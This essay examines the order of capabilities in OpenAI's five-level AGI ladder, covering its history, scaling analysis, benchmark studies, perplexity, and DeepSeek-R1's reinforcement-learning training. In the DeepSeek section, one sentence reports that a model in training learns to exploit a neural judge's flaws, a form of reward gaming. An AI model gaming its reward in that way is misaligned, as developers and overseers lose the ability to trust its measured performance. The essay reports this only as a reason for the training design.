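# The order of capabilities in OpenAI's five-level AGI ladder

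## What OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024

OpenAI's five levels are a scale for tracking how close artificial intelligence has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). From lowest to highest, the levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Systems that solve problems therefore come before systems that act, which come before systems that invent. OpenAI has never published a full argument for this order. The public record consists of press reports about one staff meeting, second-hand knowledge of an unreleased OpenAI paper, and remarks by OpenAI executives in interviews and on stage.

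OpenAI showed its staff the ladder at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it on Thursday 11 July. PYMNTS, a trade news site, gives both dates. Bloomberg's story appeared on Bloomberg Law as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), and TechCentral, a South African news site, republished it in full. Most of the story's information came from an OpenAI spokesperson, so the company acknowledged the ladder from the start.

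Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI created the levels. They considered the scale a work in progress and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board, then possibly adjust it. They also planned to share it with investors and others outside the company. Bloomberg described the ladder as OpenAI's latest attempt to explain its thinking about safety and the future of AI, and gave no argument for the order of the levels.

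Executives told the staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and on the cusp of level 2. At the same meeting they demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4. A person familiar with the discussion, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, said OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills amounting to human-like reasoning. The spokesperson said only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities internally. Quartz's retelling left out that this was OpenAI's view and said the demonstration showed human-like reasoning skills. Neither account includes a test result, so the demonstration is mainly evidence of what OpenAI believed in July 2024.

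In the same few days, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry (formerly Q*), which aimed at models that reason at a human level, plan ahead and work through multistep problems. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* covers both reports but treats them as separate, and does not suggest that the staff saw an early form of Strawberry.

### The technology behind the labels

A 2024 chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The model then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability it gives to a whole text is therefore the product of these probabilities: P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on, where the bar means "given".

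During pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions. Engineers run a very large body of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the fragment that came next. The resulting model can continue any text but isn't designed for a particular use. Further training turns it into one that answers questions in a conversation.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, traces the combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning to the company's beginnings. In *How To Build The Future*, an interview that the start-up investor Y Combinator published in November 2024, he recalled a flip chart from an early staff retreat. It listed unsupervised learning,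 the family of methods that includes pretraining, as one goal and "solve RL" (reinforcement learning) as another.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, used a crossword to explain its use in a March 2025 talk, as reported by the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity. A solver has three candidates for a five-letter word across and writes one in. The next clue, going down, shows that the second letter must be an A, so the solver crosses the word out and tries another. A model that writes out its steps can also find a mistake and go back, which a model that answers at once cannot do. OpenAI trained its o-series models, beginning with o1 in September 2024, to work this way.

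An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user. In the common design, software runs a language model in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a command to run a program, then the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or a person stops it. A single round of training can also teach a model both to reason and to act. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* says the main innovation of o3, a successor to o1, was the use of reinforcement learning to teach it to search the web and use tools in the middle of its chain of thought.

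The ladder does not follow the order of OpenAI's own research. Altman recalled in the same interview that the company began with robots and agents that played video games, and that the language model GPT-3 came a few years later. Those early agents learned to act without learning to converse. But each was good at only one game or physical task, and the ladder concerns systems that people might see as steps towards general intelligence.

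### Three wordings of the levels

Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document with the five labels and a few words on each, which Axios lists. Bloomberg's story also describes some of the levels more fully, and these descriptions do not always match the labels. OpenAI's unpublished paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", has a third wording. Wired saw a September 2024 version of the paper and reported its wording of the first two levels in 2025.

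| Level | OpenAI's document, as listed by Axios | Bloomberg's text, as carried by TechCentral | Unpublished paper, September 2024, as reported by Wired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people | Uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools | Does more sophisticated tasks, including some that take a trained expert an hour |
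| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Spends several days taking actions for a user | Not reported |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations | Not reported |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same | Not reported |

The difference between the first two wordings matters most at levels 3 and 4. A program that books a restaurant table takes an action, so it would qualify as an agent under the document's brief wording. Bloomberg's wording is much more demanding because a system that works for several days has to detect and correct its own mistakes without supervision. At level 4, the document describes AI that can "aid in invention", which a good search engine arguably does for a chemist. In Bloomberg's version, the system produces the innovation itself. Whether level 4 has arrived depends on which reading is used,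 and OpenAI did not publicly choose one in 2024.

Bloomberg's account compares the "human-level" problem solving of level 2 to that of someone with a doctorate, rather than an average adult, working on basic problems without tools. Without a calculator, a library or a computer, the expert can do only what a mind can do on its own, which is roughly what a language model can do without a search engine. The restriction also separates level 2 from level 3, since using a tool is already a kind of action. Axios doubted that this made things clearer, because a phrase like "human-level problem solving" might prove as hard to define as AGI itself.

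The paper defines its levels on a different principle. Level 1 is based on how well a system performs compared with a beginner. Level 2 requires harder work, measured partly by time, with tasks that would take a trained expert an hour. Neither definition names a new kind of activity. An hour of expert work might be a proof done entirely in the head, or it might be repairing a program by running it repeatedly, which involves taking actions. Under the paper's wording, moving from level 1 to level 2 may only mean that a system does the same sort of thing better and for longer, whereas in the July document it means that the system has begun to do something else.

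The two scales can therefore place the same system at different levels. Suppose a coding assistant can finish hour-long repairs with its tools but fails at physics problems that a doctoral graduate could solve on paper. By the paper's test, it has a good claim to level 2. By the July wording, it shows some of what defines level 3 without meeting level 2, although a ladder implies that systems reach the levels in order. The paper's order is also easier to defend, because few would dispute that an expert's hour-long tasks are harder than a beginner's tasks, whereas ranking kinds of activity requires an argument. How the paper graded the upper three levels is unknown, and it may well have gone back to kinds of activity for those.

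### Why the paper stayed unpublished

Wired's sources named OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as one reason the paper never appeared. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and held a licence to its technology. Goldman quotes OpenAI's description of its own structure, under which the board decides when OpenAI has attained AGI, and such a system falls outside Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms. An OpenAI paper that graded its models' progress towards AGI could have become evidence in a dispute over when the licence ends.

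OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back because of Microsoft, and no document has come to light that settles the matter. But the clause is on record, and it gave both companies a stake in how the stages were defined, because an early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations and cut short Microsoft's licence.

Goldman had raised OpenAI's commercial interests the day after Bloomberg's report. She noted that none of the five levels uses the word AGI and suspected that the vagueness suited the company. She also thought it was convenient for OpenAI to be nearly at level 2, since this showed that it was neither lagging behind nor racing ahead. She inferred this from the company's interests. Her argument does not bear on whether the levels are in the right order, but it is a reason to treat OpenAI's statements about the level it has reached with some care.

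### What OpenAI has claimed since

Altman made the first claim to a new level within three months. At DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, at the start of October 2024, he listed the five labels, added "roughly", and said that with o1 the company had "clearly got to level two". The commentary video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024) plays the clip and assesses the claim. Its narrator thought it had become easier to find a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than one that the adult solves and o1 fails, although people still did better than the models on SimpleBench, a test he created. He also cited SciCode, a set of programming problems from real scientific research, on which the preview version of o1 scored 7.7%. He thought SciCode suited level 4 better than level 2. Another viewer might count the score against the claim because many of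 the people who solve such problems hold doctorates, but they use tools that Bloomberg's definition rules out.

In the Y Combinator interview a month later, Altman repeated that OpenAI had reached level 2 with o1, this time adding "we think". He also said that people had come to use the term AGI for all kinds of things, so OpenAI had set down its "best guess roughly of the order of things". This is the nearest thing to an official account of the sequence. It is only a guess about the order in which capabilities will arrive, and it does not commit OpenAI to the view that each one depends on the one before.

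His descriptions of the upper levels in that interview also differ from Bloomberg's. He said agents would take on longer tasks, interact repeatedly with an environment, and ask people for help when they needed it. An innovator would resemble a scientist who explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period until it makes sense. He conceded that Level 5 was "slightly amorphous" and described it as the same thing at the scale of a whole company. These descriptions distinguish the levels largely by time and scale, as the unpublished paper does.

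The record is less clear on level 3. At a Goldman Sachs conference in London on 5 March 2025, Friar described the five steps and gave the lower ones a year each: chatbots in 2023, reasoning in 2024, and agents in 2025. Wenxuecity's report opens by stating that OpenAI had reached the third stage, but it attributes to Friar only the weaker claim that 2025 would be the year of agents.

Friar named three agents: Deep Research, which writes long research reports; Operator, which carries out tasks on websites; and a software engineer, not yet released, that would build applications, test them and write the documentation. The report does not describe any of them working for several days on end. On level 4, Friar said academics had told OpenAI that its models were proposing new ideas in their fields, but that those ideas still needed checking.

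Later in 2025, OpenAI's leaders began to set goals that had dates and concerned a single occupation. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said on a livestream that the company expected AI to be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information. Altman had hinted at a similar measure at DevDay, where he said that a system materially better than all of OpenAI at AI research would feel like an important discontinuity. The goals don't match any single level, since an intern's research may mean running experiments that someone else designed, which is closer to an agent's work than to an innovator's.

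The company's claims of September 2026 also come without level numbers. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a reposted news report. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI at best a very poorly defined term, the same complaint he had made when he introduced the ladder two years before.

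That month, OpenAI also announced that it had reached the research-intern goal by its own measurements. Fortune (2026) reports some of the figures behind the announcement. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, and several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of that work. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

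OpenAI reported these numbers itself and they cover only its own research, but they allow a rough comparison with level 3. Altman describes an agent that may ask people for help, so by his description an intervention does not necessarily count against it. Bloomberg describes an agent that works for several days, so an eight-hour task falls short whether or not anyone intervenes.

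## What it means to put capabilities in order

Anyone who says that agents come after reasoners is making at least one of four claims. Agents may be harder to build than reasoners. They may be impossible to build without reasoning. They may be riskier, because they act with less supervision. Or OpenAI may have planned to release them later. Altman's "best guess" about the sequence fits any of the four, but each needs different evidence.

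Pass rates provide evidence about difficulty. If eighty of a hundred systems pass a reasoning test and ten pass an agent test, the agent test is harder for those systems. It may still be easier for people, since most adults can book a train ticket online but few can solve a doctoral physics problem.

A claim that reasoning is a prerequisite for acting is stronger. A single system that acts well but reasons badly would refute it, even if many other systems do both well. The absence of such a system doesn't prove the claim, because developers may never have tried to build one. Researchers can get better evidence by weakening a system's reasoning, leaving everything else unchanged, and testing whether it can still act.

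Risk depends on what people let a system do as well as on what it can do. A weak model with access to a bank account can cause more damage than a strong one that only answers questions. Evidence about risk therefore comes from incidents, safety tests and the permissions users grant. Google DeepMind's scheme for grading AI rates autonomy separately from performance.

Records of a company's plans include launch dates and statements to investors. Friar's timetable of one level a year is also such a record, because it shows when OpenAI expected to have each product. A company may also hold back a finished capability because it seems dangerous or costs too much to run, in which case the order of release differs from the order of invention.

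Capabilities can appear in a perfectly regular order even if none is a prerequisite for another. Every growing child can reach the light switch before the top shelf, but reaching the switch doesn't help the child reach the shelf. Both abilities come from growing taller.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could have the same effect in AI. Suppose three capabilities appear when compute passes the thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃ respectively. As developers increase compute, the capabilities will always appear in that order, even though none depends on another. Trying to train a model for the third capability alone would help distinguish this common cause from a prerequisite, because it could not work if the third capability required the first.

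### Cumulative scales

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman precisely defined the strict form of an ordering as a cumulative scale, in which passing any test implies passing all the lower ones. School arithmetic comes close, since a pupil who can do long division can almost certainly multiply, and one who can multiply can add. If the scale holds, knowing how many tests a pupil has passed is enough to know which ones. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* quotes Guttman's 1944 description of the scalogram, a chart he used to look for such patterns, with a row for each type of person and a column for each category of answer.

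A capability profile lists which of OpenAI's five levels a system meets. Each level is either met or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. A strict ladder allows only six of them: no levels, level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. In the other 26, the system meets some level but misses a lower one. If a fair coin toss decided each level, about 19% of systems would still fit the ladder by chance.

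Real data rarely fit perfectly, so researchers measure how far they depart from the scale. The coefficient of reproducibility is

1 − (number of errors ÷ total number of entries).

A perfect cumulative scale scores 1, and *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. The invented table below has four systems and five levels, which makes 20 entries.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Errors |
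|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1 |

An error is an entry that would have to change for the row to fit the ladder. System C would fit if it passed level 2, and system D would fit if it passed level 4. These two errors give a coefficient of 1 − 2/20 = 0.90, which just meets the threshold.

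The result depends on the counting method. Another common method compares each system's results with the ladder profile that has the same number of passes and counts every mismatch. System C has two passes, so the matching profile has passes at levels 1 and 2, which gives two mismatches. System D also has two mismatches, so the same table has four errors and a coefficient of 0.80.

A coefficient can also be high even when the ladder adds little to the prediction. In the invented table, every system passes level 1 and fails level 4, so those columns can be predicted without the ladder. Guessing the most common result in each column gets 15 of the 20 entries right, or 0.75. The ladder therefore adds 0.15 out of a possible 0.25. In CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, with ten respondents and five questions, the most common answers alone reproduce 0.60 of the entries and the scale reproduces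 0.90, a much larger improvement. *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) gives two other ways to work out how much of the coefficient is due to chance.

Almost any current language model passes level 1, and none has clearly passed level 5. These results would fit the ladder whether or not its order is correct. Only systems that differ in which of the middle levels they pass can test the order. Successive models from one company hardly count as independent cases, because the same people build them with much the same methods.

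### Manheim's objection

The researcher David Manheim argued in 2024, soon after Bloomberg's report, that the five descriptions are not levels. He knew of the ladder only second-hand and acknowledged that OpenAI's full system might address his objection.

Manheim began with the claim that the ladder measures progress towards human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind like a human one but much faster, a mind of much higher quality, and a system that does better by combining many lesser minds. Manheim thought a level 2 system would arguably already fit the first description, because it would solve doctoral-level problems far faster than a person. A level 4 system that discovers things humans have not might have a mind of higher quality. A level 5 system, whose many parts do the work of an organization, resembles the combination of lesser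 minds.

OpenAI could reply that it means systems only as capable as people and their organizations. Manheim argued that the descriptions would then refer to conceptually distinct applications, pathways or outcomes. A company might pursue any of them without passing through the others.

Manheim's other argument was about what the word "levels" implies. To use the five descriptions as a measure of progress, OpenAI would have to know what each stage requires and have reason to expect the stages in that order, and he doubted both. Many people act competently in the world without being able to do what someone with a doctorate can do unassisted, and many organizations run without any such person. Developers were already working on agents meant to run for days without supervision. These failed partly because of the underlying models and partly because nobody had yet built good enough structures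 around them. Those structures might improve before or after the models' reasoning does.

He concluded that OpenAI's next major model could reach level 3 without level 2 (an agent that lacks doctoral-level reasoning), level 4 without level 3 (an innovator that cannot work alone for several days), or level 5 without level 4 (an organization that does not invent). All three are among the 26 profiles that a cumulative scale rules out. He thought it more likely that the levels were a marketing device, meant to make OpenAI's systems seem predictable, than that OpenAI had a good answer.

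Goldman also imagined OpenAI suddenly announcing a breakthrough that skips a level or two. That would be a smaller problem for the ladder than Manheim's systems, whose gaps remain. A system that went from level 2 to level 5 in one release would disrupt the expected timing, but if it could do everything in between, its capabilities would still fit the ladder's order.

The best reply to Manheim is that a rough forecast needs only a usual order. Most babies crawl before they walk. Some walk without ever crawling, so crawling is not a prerequisite, but a parent who sees a baby crawl can still reasonably expect walking to come next. Altman offered the ladder as a forecast of this kind. Manheim's human examples are also weaker evidence against a forecast than against a prerequisite. They show that people can act without advanced reasoning, but not which of the two engineers will reach first when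 they start from a language model.

If systems only usually gain these capabilities in order, reaching level 3 does not establish that a system meets level 2. Someone has to test for each level separately, and a single number no longer describes the system. The claim that the order is usual also needs evidence from more cases, since one sequence of levels at one company cannot show what is usual.

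### Where the pass mark lies

Even a usual order depends on how well a system has to do to count as having reached a level. The invented scores below are for four successive models from one developer on two tests, one of doctoral-level problems and one of jobs that take several days.

| Model | Problems solved | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% |
| Second | 65% | 35% |
| Third | 80% | 55% |
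| Fourth | 92% | 70% |

If an agent is a system that finishes at least half the jobs, the third model is the first agent. If a reasoner has to solve 60% of the problems, the second model qualifies, so reasoners come before agents. Raising that threshold to 90% reverses the order for the same models, because only the fourth then qualifies as a reasoner.

Using the same passing score for both tests doesn't help. At any shared score, these models become reasoners no later than they become agents, but 60% on a set of physics problems has no fixed relation to 60% on a set of office jobs, because choosing different questions could make either test harder.

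The two wordings of level 3, one brief and one demanding, leave this choice open. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) adds a reason why no single threshold would suit every capability. The last fraction of a percentage point of reliability may be all that matters for an autopilot, while any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs could transform a field.

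Levels 3 and 4 may require different success rates. An agent that completes one job in a thousand is useless, but a system that makes one real discovery in a thousand attempts might deserve to be called an innovator, provided someone can identify the real discovery. If the levels are judged this way, level 4 could well arrive before level 3.

### Evidence for a single scale

The ladder would be better supported if all of a model's capabilities improved together. Each level could then be a point on a single scale, and a model that had reached a high level would have passed all the lower ones. Researchers look for such a scale in scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing models.

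The usual method is principal component analysis. It takes a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. The second component captures the most of what is left, and so on. If the first component captures nearly all the variation, one number per model is enough to summarize the scores.

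Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 pretrained models from 21 families. Their eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and other languages. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three about 97%. Within each family, the components rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

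S ≈ θ × log C + ν

Here S is the model's score on a component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are numbers that differ between model families. Some families improved more for the same compute than others, but they moved along the same few dimensions, a pattern that a common cause would produce.

The same study is relevant to Manheim's idea of separate pathways. Ruan and colleagues built a formula that predicts how well a model will do as an agent, using only its results on benchmarks that involve no agent tasks. They fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's results as an agent. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. So in 2024 skill at agent tasks was largely predictable from other skills, although this doesn't show that it depended on them. The study also predates reasoning models.

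Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, maintains a current single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, places models and benchmarks on one line. In the form that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

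C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α_b = 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

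If every benchmark had the same α, this formula would put them in the same order of difficulty for every model. When two benchmarks have different values of α, their curves cross, so the one that is harder for a weak model may be easier for a strong model.

The formula fits because benchmarks rank models in broadly similar orders. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

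Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. As Epoch points out, such models, GPT-2 and the models of 2025 for example, will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran a stricter test by comparing models of the same period on four benchmarks. One component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A further component seemed to separate models that are good at long searches for an answer from models that recall a wide range of facts. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the split.

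*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed a larger sample, 156 models on ten benchmarks, and found a figure in between, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variation. The share was lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analysed the scores behind Epoch's index, including tests of vision and agent work. Only one other component stood out from noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on it did better at agent tasks than their general capability would predict, and worse at vision and the hardest mathematics. Several Claude models, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored highest on this component, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

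This small component matters more to the ladder than its size suggests, because it contrasts skill at acting with skill at solving hard problems. Two companies with equally capable models overall might reach levels 2 and 3 in opposite orders, depending on what each chose to work on and where the pass marks were set.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and companies pay to develop them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not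 also become outstanding at mathematics. In a contingent world, the order of the levels would partly reflect which abilities companies chose to fund first. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and says that a highly specialized model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

### Uneven profiles

Capabilities follow a much less regular pattern when models are compared with people than when they are compared with each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a well-tested theory of human intelligence, and scores each out of 10. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

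The totals hide large gaps between abilities. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 all 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, 4 for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories. GPT-4 gets 8 for general knowledge and none for reasoning. These scores are from 2025 and don't cover the models of late 2026, but they show that a system can match an educated adult in one ability and entirely lack another.

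A single scale based on a dominant first component may rank models well and still not reveal what they all lack, because principal component analysis uses only the differences between models. If every model in a sample scores zero for long-term memory, that ability contributes no variation and the analysis cannot detect the gap, however serious it is. OpenAI's levels compare systems with doctorate-holders and with whole organizations, so abilities that every model lacks could keep systems from reaching a level that looks close on the index.

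*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores because exceptional performance in one domain can hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root would instead give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, since each scores zero in at least one domain. Averaging suits tasks in which strengths make up for weaknesses, and multiplying suits tasks that need every ability at once.

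*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties and reports the results as a profile instead of combining them into one score. A system might fall below the median person on at least one faculty, beat the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. The last two standards form a cumulative scale by definition, because any system that reaches the 99th percentile has also passed the median. This order doesn't depend on whether reasoning comes before attention or memory. OpenAI's levels name different activities, so their definitions don't guarantee that a system at one level can do what the lower levels describe.

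### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress, one that is not defined by activities. Pachocki set out the proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In a second post on 30 November, which Altman and Brockman co-wrote according to A News, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it with other evaluations to set thresholds. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

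Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N fragments, it is

exp(−(1/N) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)]),

where each P is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Lower is better. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this number, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains.

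Pachocki matched the scores to what OpenAI's models could do. GPT-3.5, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

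The sequence resembles the ladder's, with conversation, then reasoning, then discovery, although none of the scores marks the arrival of agents as such. It also illustrates an order that comes from a common cause, because Pachocki treats the capabilities as products of better prediction and does not argue that each one needs the one before. He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which capability would appear at which score. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Developers can use the measure to anticipate that something new may be coming, but not to predict whether it will be a better agent or a better mathematician.

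OpenAI itself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. The score also has an unknown floor, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable, and gains will look smaller as models approach it. The published scores come from OpenAI's internal code, on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 would score misleadingly badly because of their training data. Training a model to reason also doesn't improve its perplexity, even though it greatly increases what the model can do.

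Scores are also difficult to compare between companies because models divide text into fragments in different ways, which changes the score. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is comparable with OpenAI's figure because Microsoft had access to the same test text and divides it in the same way. Other companies would need a different unit, such as information per byte of text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model accurate. It also notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

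The scale leaves out later training, which is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to put the five levels on it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That period includes both o1 and the agents that Friar named.

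## From chatbots to reasoners

Chatbots are the lowest level because OpenAI began its scale with a product it was already selling, ChatGPT, which had been available since November 2022. After o1 came out, Altman said that "this move from one to two took a while", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*. He was describing how long the step took, which doesn't establish whether a system has to converse before it can reason.

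There is a plausible case that a reasoner must first be a chatbot. It has to understand ordinary language, because most problems are stated in it. Its chain of thought is also text, so it has to write coherently for pages at a time. It also needs to know relevant facts and methods, such as some chemistry to solve a chemistry problem. A good chatbot has all of this, but most of it comes from pretraining. The later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot mainly changes how the model uses and presents what it has already learned.

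Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, makes much the same distinction. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says that pretraining and reasoning raise a model's intelligence, while post-training shapes its personality. His list of the fundamental ideas behind AGI contains the transformer (the network design behind current language models), large-scale pretraining and reasoning, but not conversation. He also recalls that OpenAI really started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

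McGrew calls reasoning the "missing piece" because early models had no scratch pad for working through problems. A model could not learn to use one just by imitating people, who publish their conclusions but keep most of their reasoning in their heads. It had to learn for itself which chains of thought lead to correct answers.

### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's set included about 26,000 mathematics questions, along with programming tasks, science questions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

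For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought followed by an answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each word fragment partly at random. A verifier then compares the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or runs the code on test cases in programming. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. DeepSeek also rewarded proper formatting of the reasoning and answer, but the examples below leave that reward out. It did not use a second neural network to judge answers to these problems because it had found that the model in training learns to exploit such a judge's flaws.

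Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rare.

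Finally, training adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Each adjustment is limited to keep the model from changing too much at once. The verifier checks only the answer, so every step in a successful chain of thought gets credit, including detours. Over many questions, training reinforces habits that often lead to correct answers, such as checking a result, more than habits that don't. DeepSeek repeated the cycle 10,400 times with 32 questions per cycle, for about 5.3 million attempts in all.

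If every attempt in a group fails, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the top of the fraction 0 for every attempt. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then exactly 0, and the model gets no signal from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on the problems from which a model has most to learn. The model also gets no signal from a group in which every attempt succeeds.

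How often this happens depends on the model's success rate before training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.006% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 97% | more than 99.99% |

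With a success rate of 20%, nearly every group of 64 attempts contains a success to learn from. At 0.1%, about 15 groups in 16 contain none, and their computation is wasted. At one in a million, a developer would have to run about 16,000 groups to expect one success.

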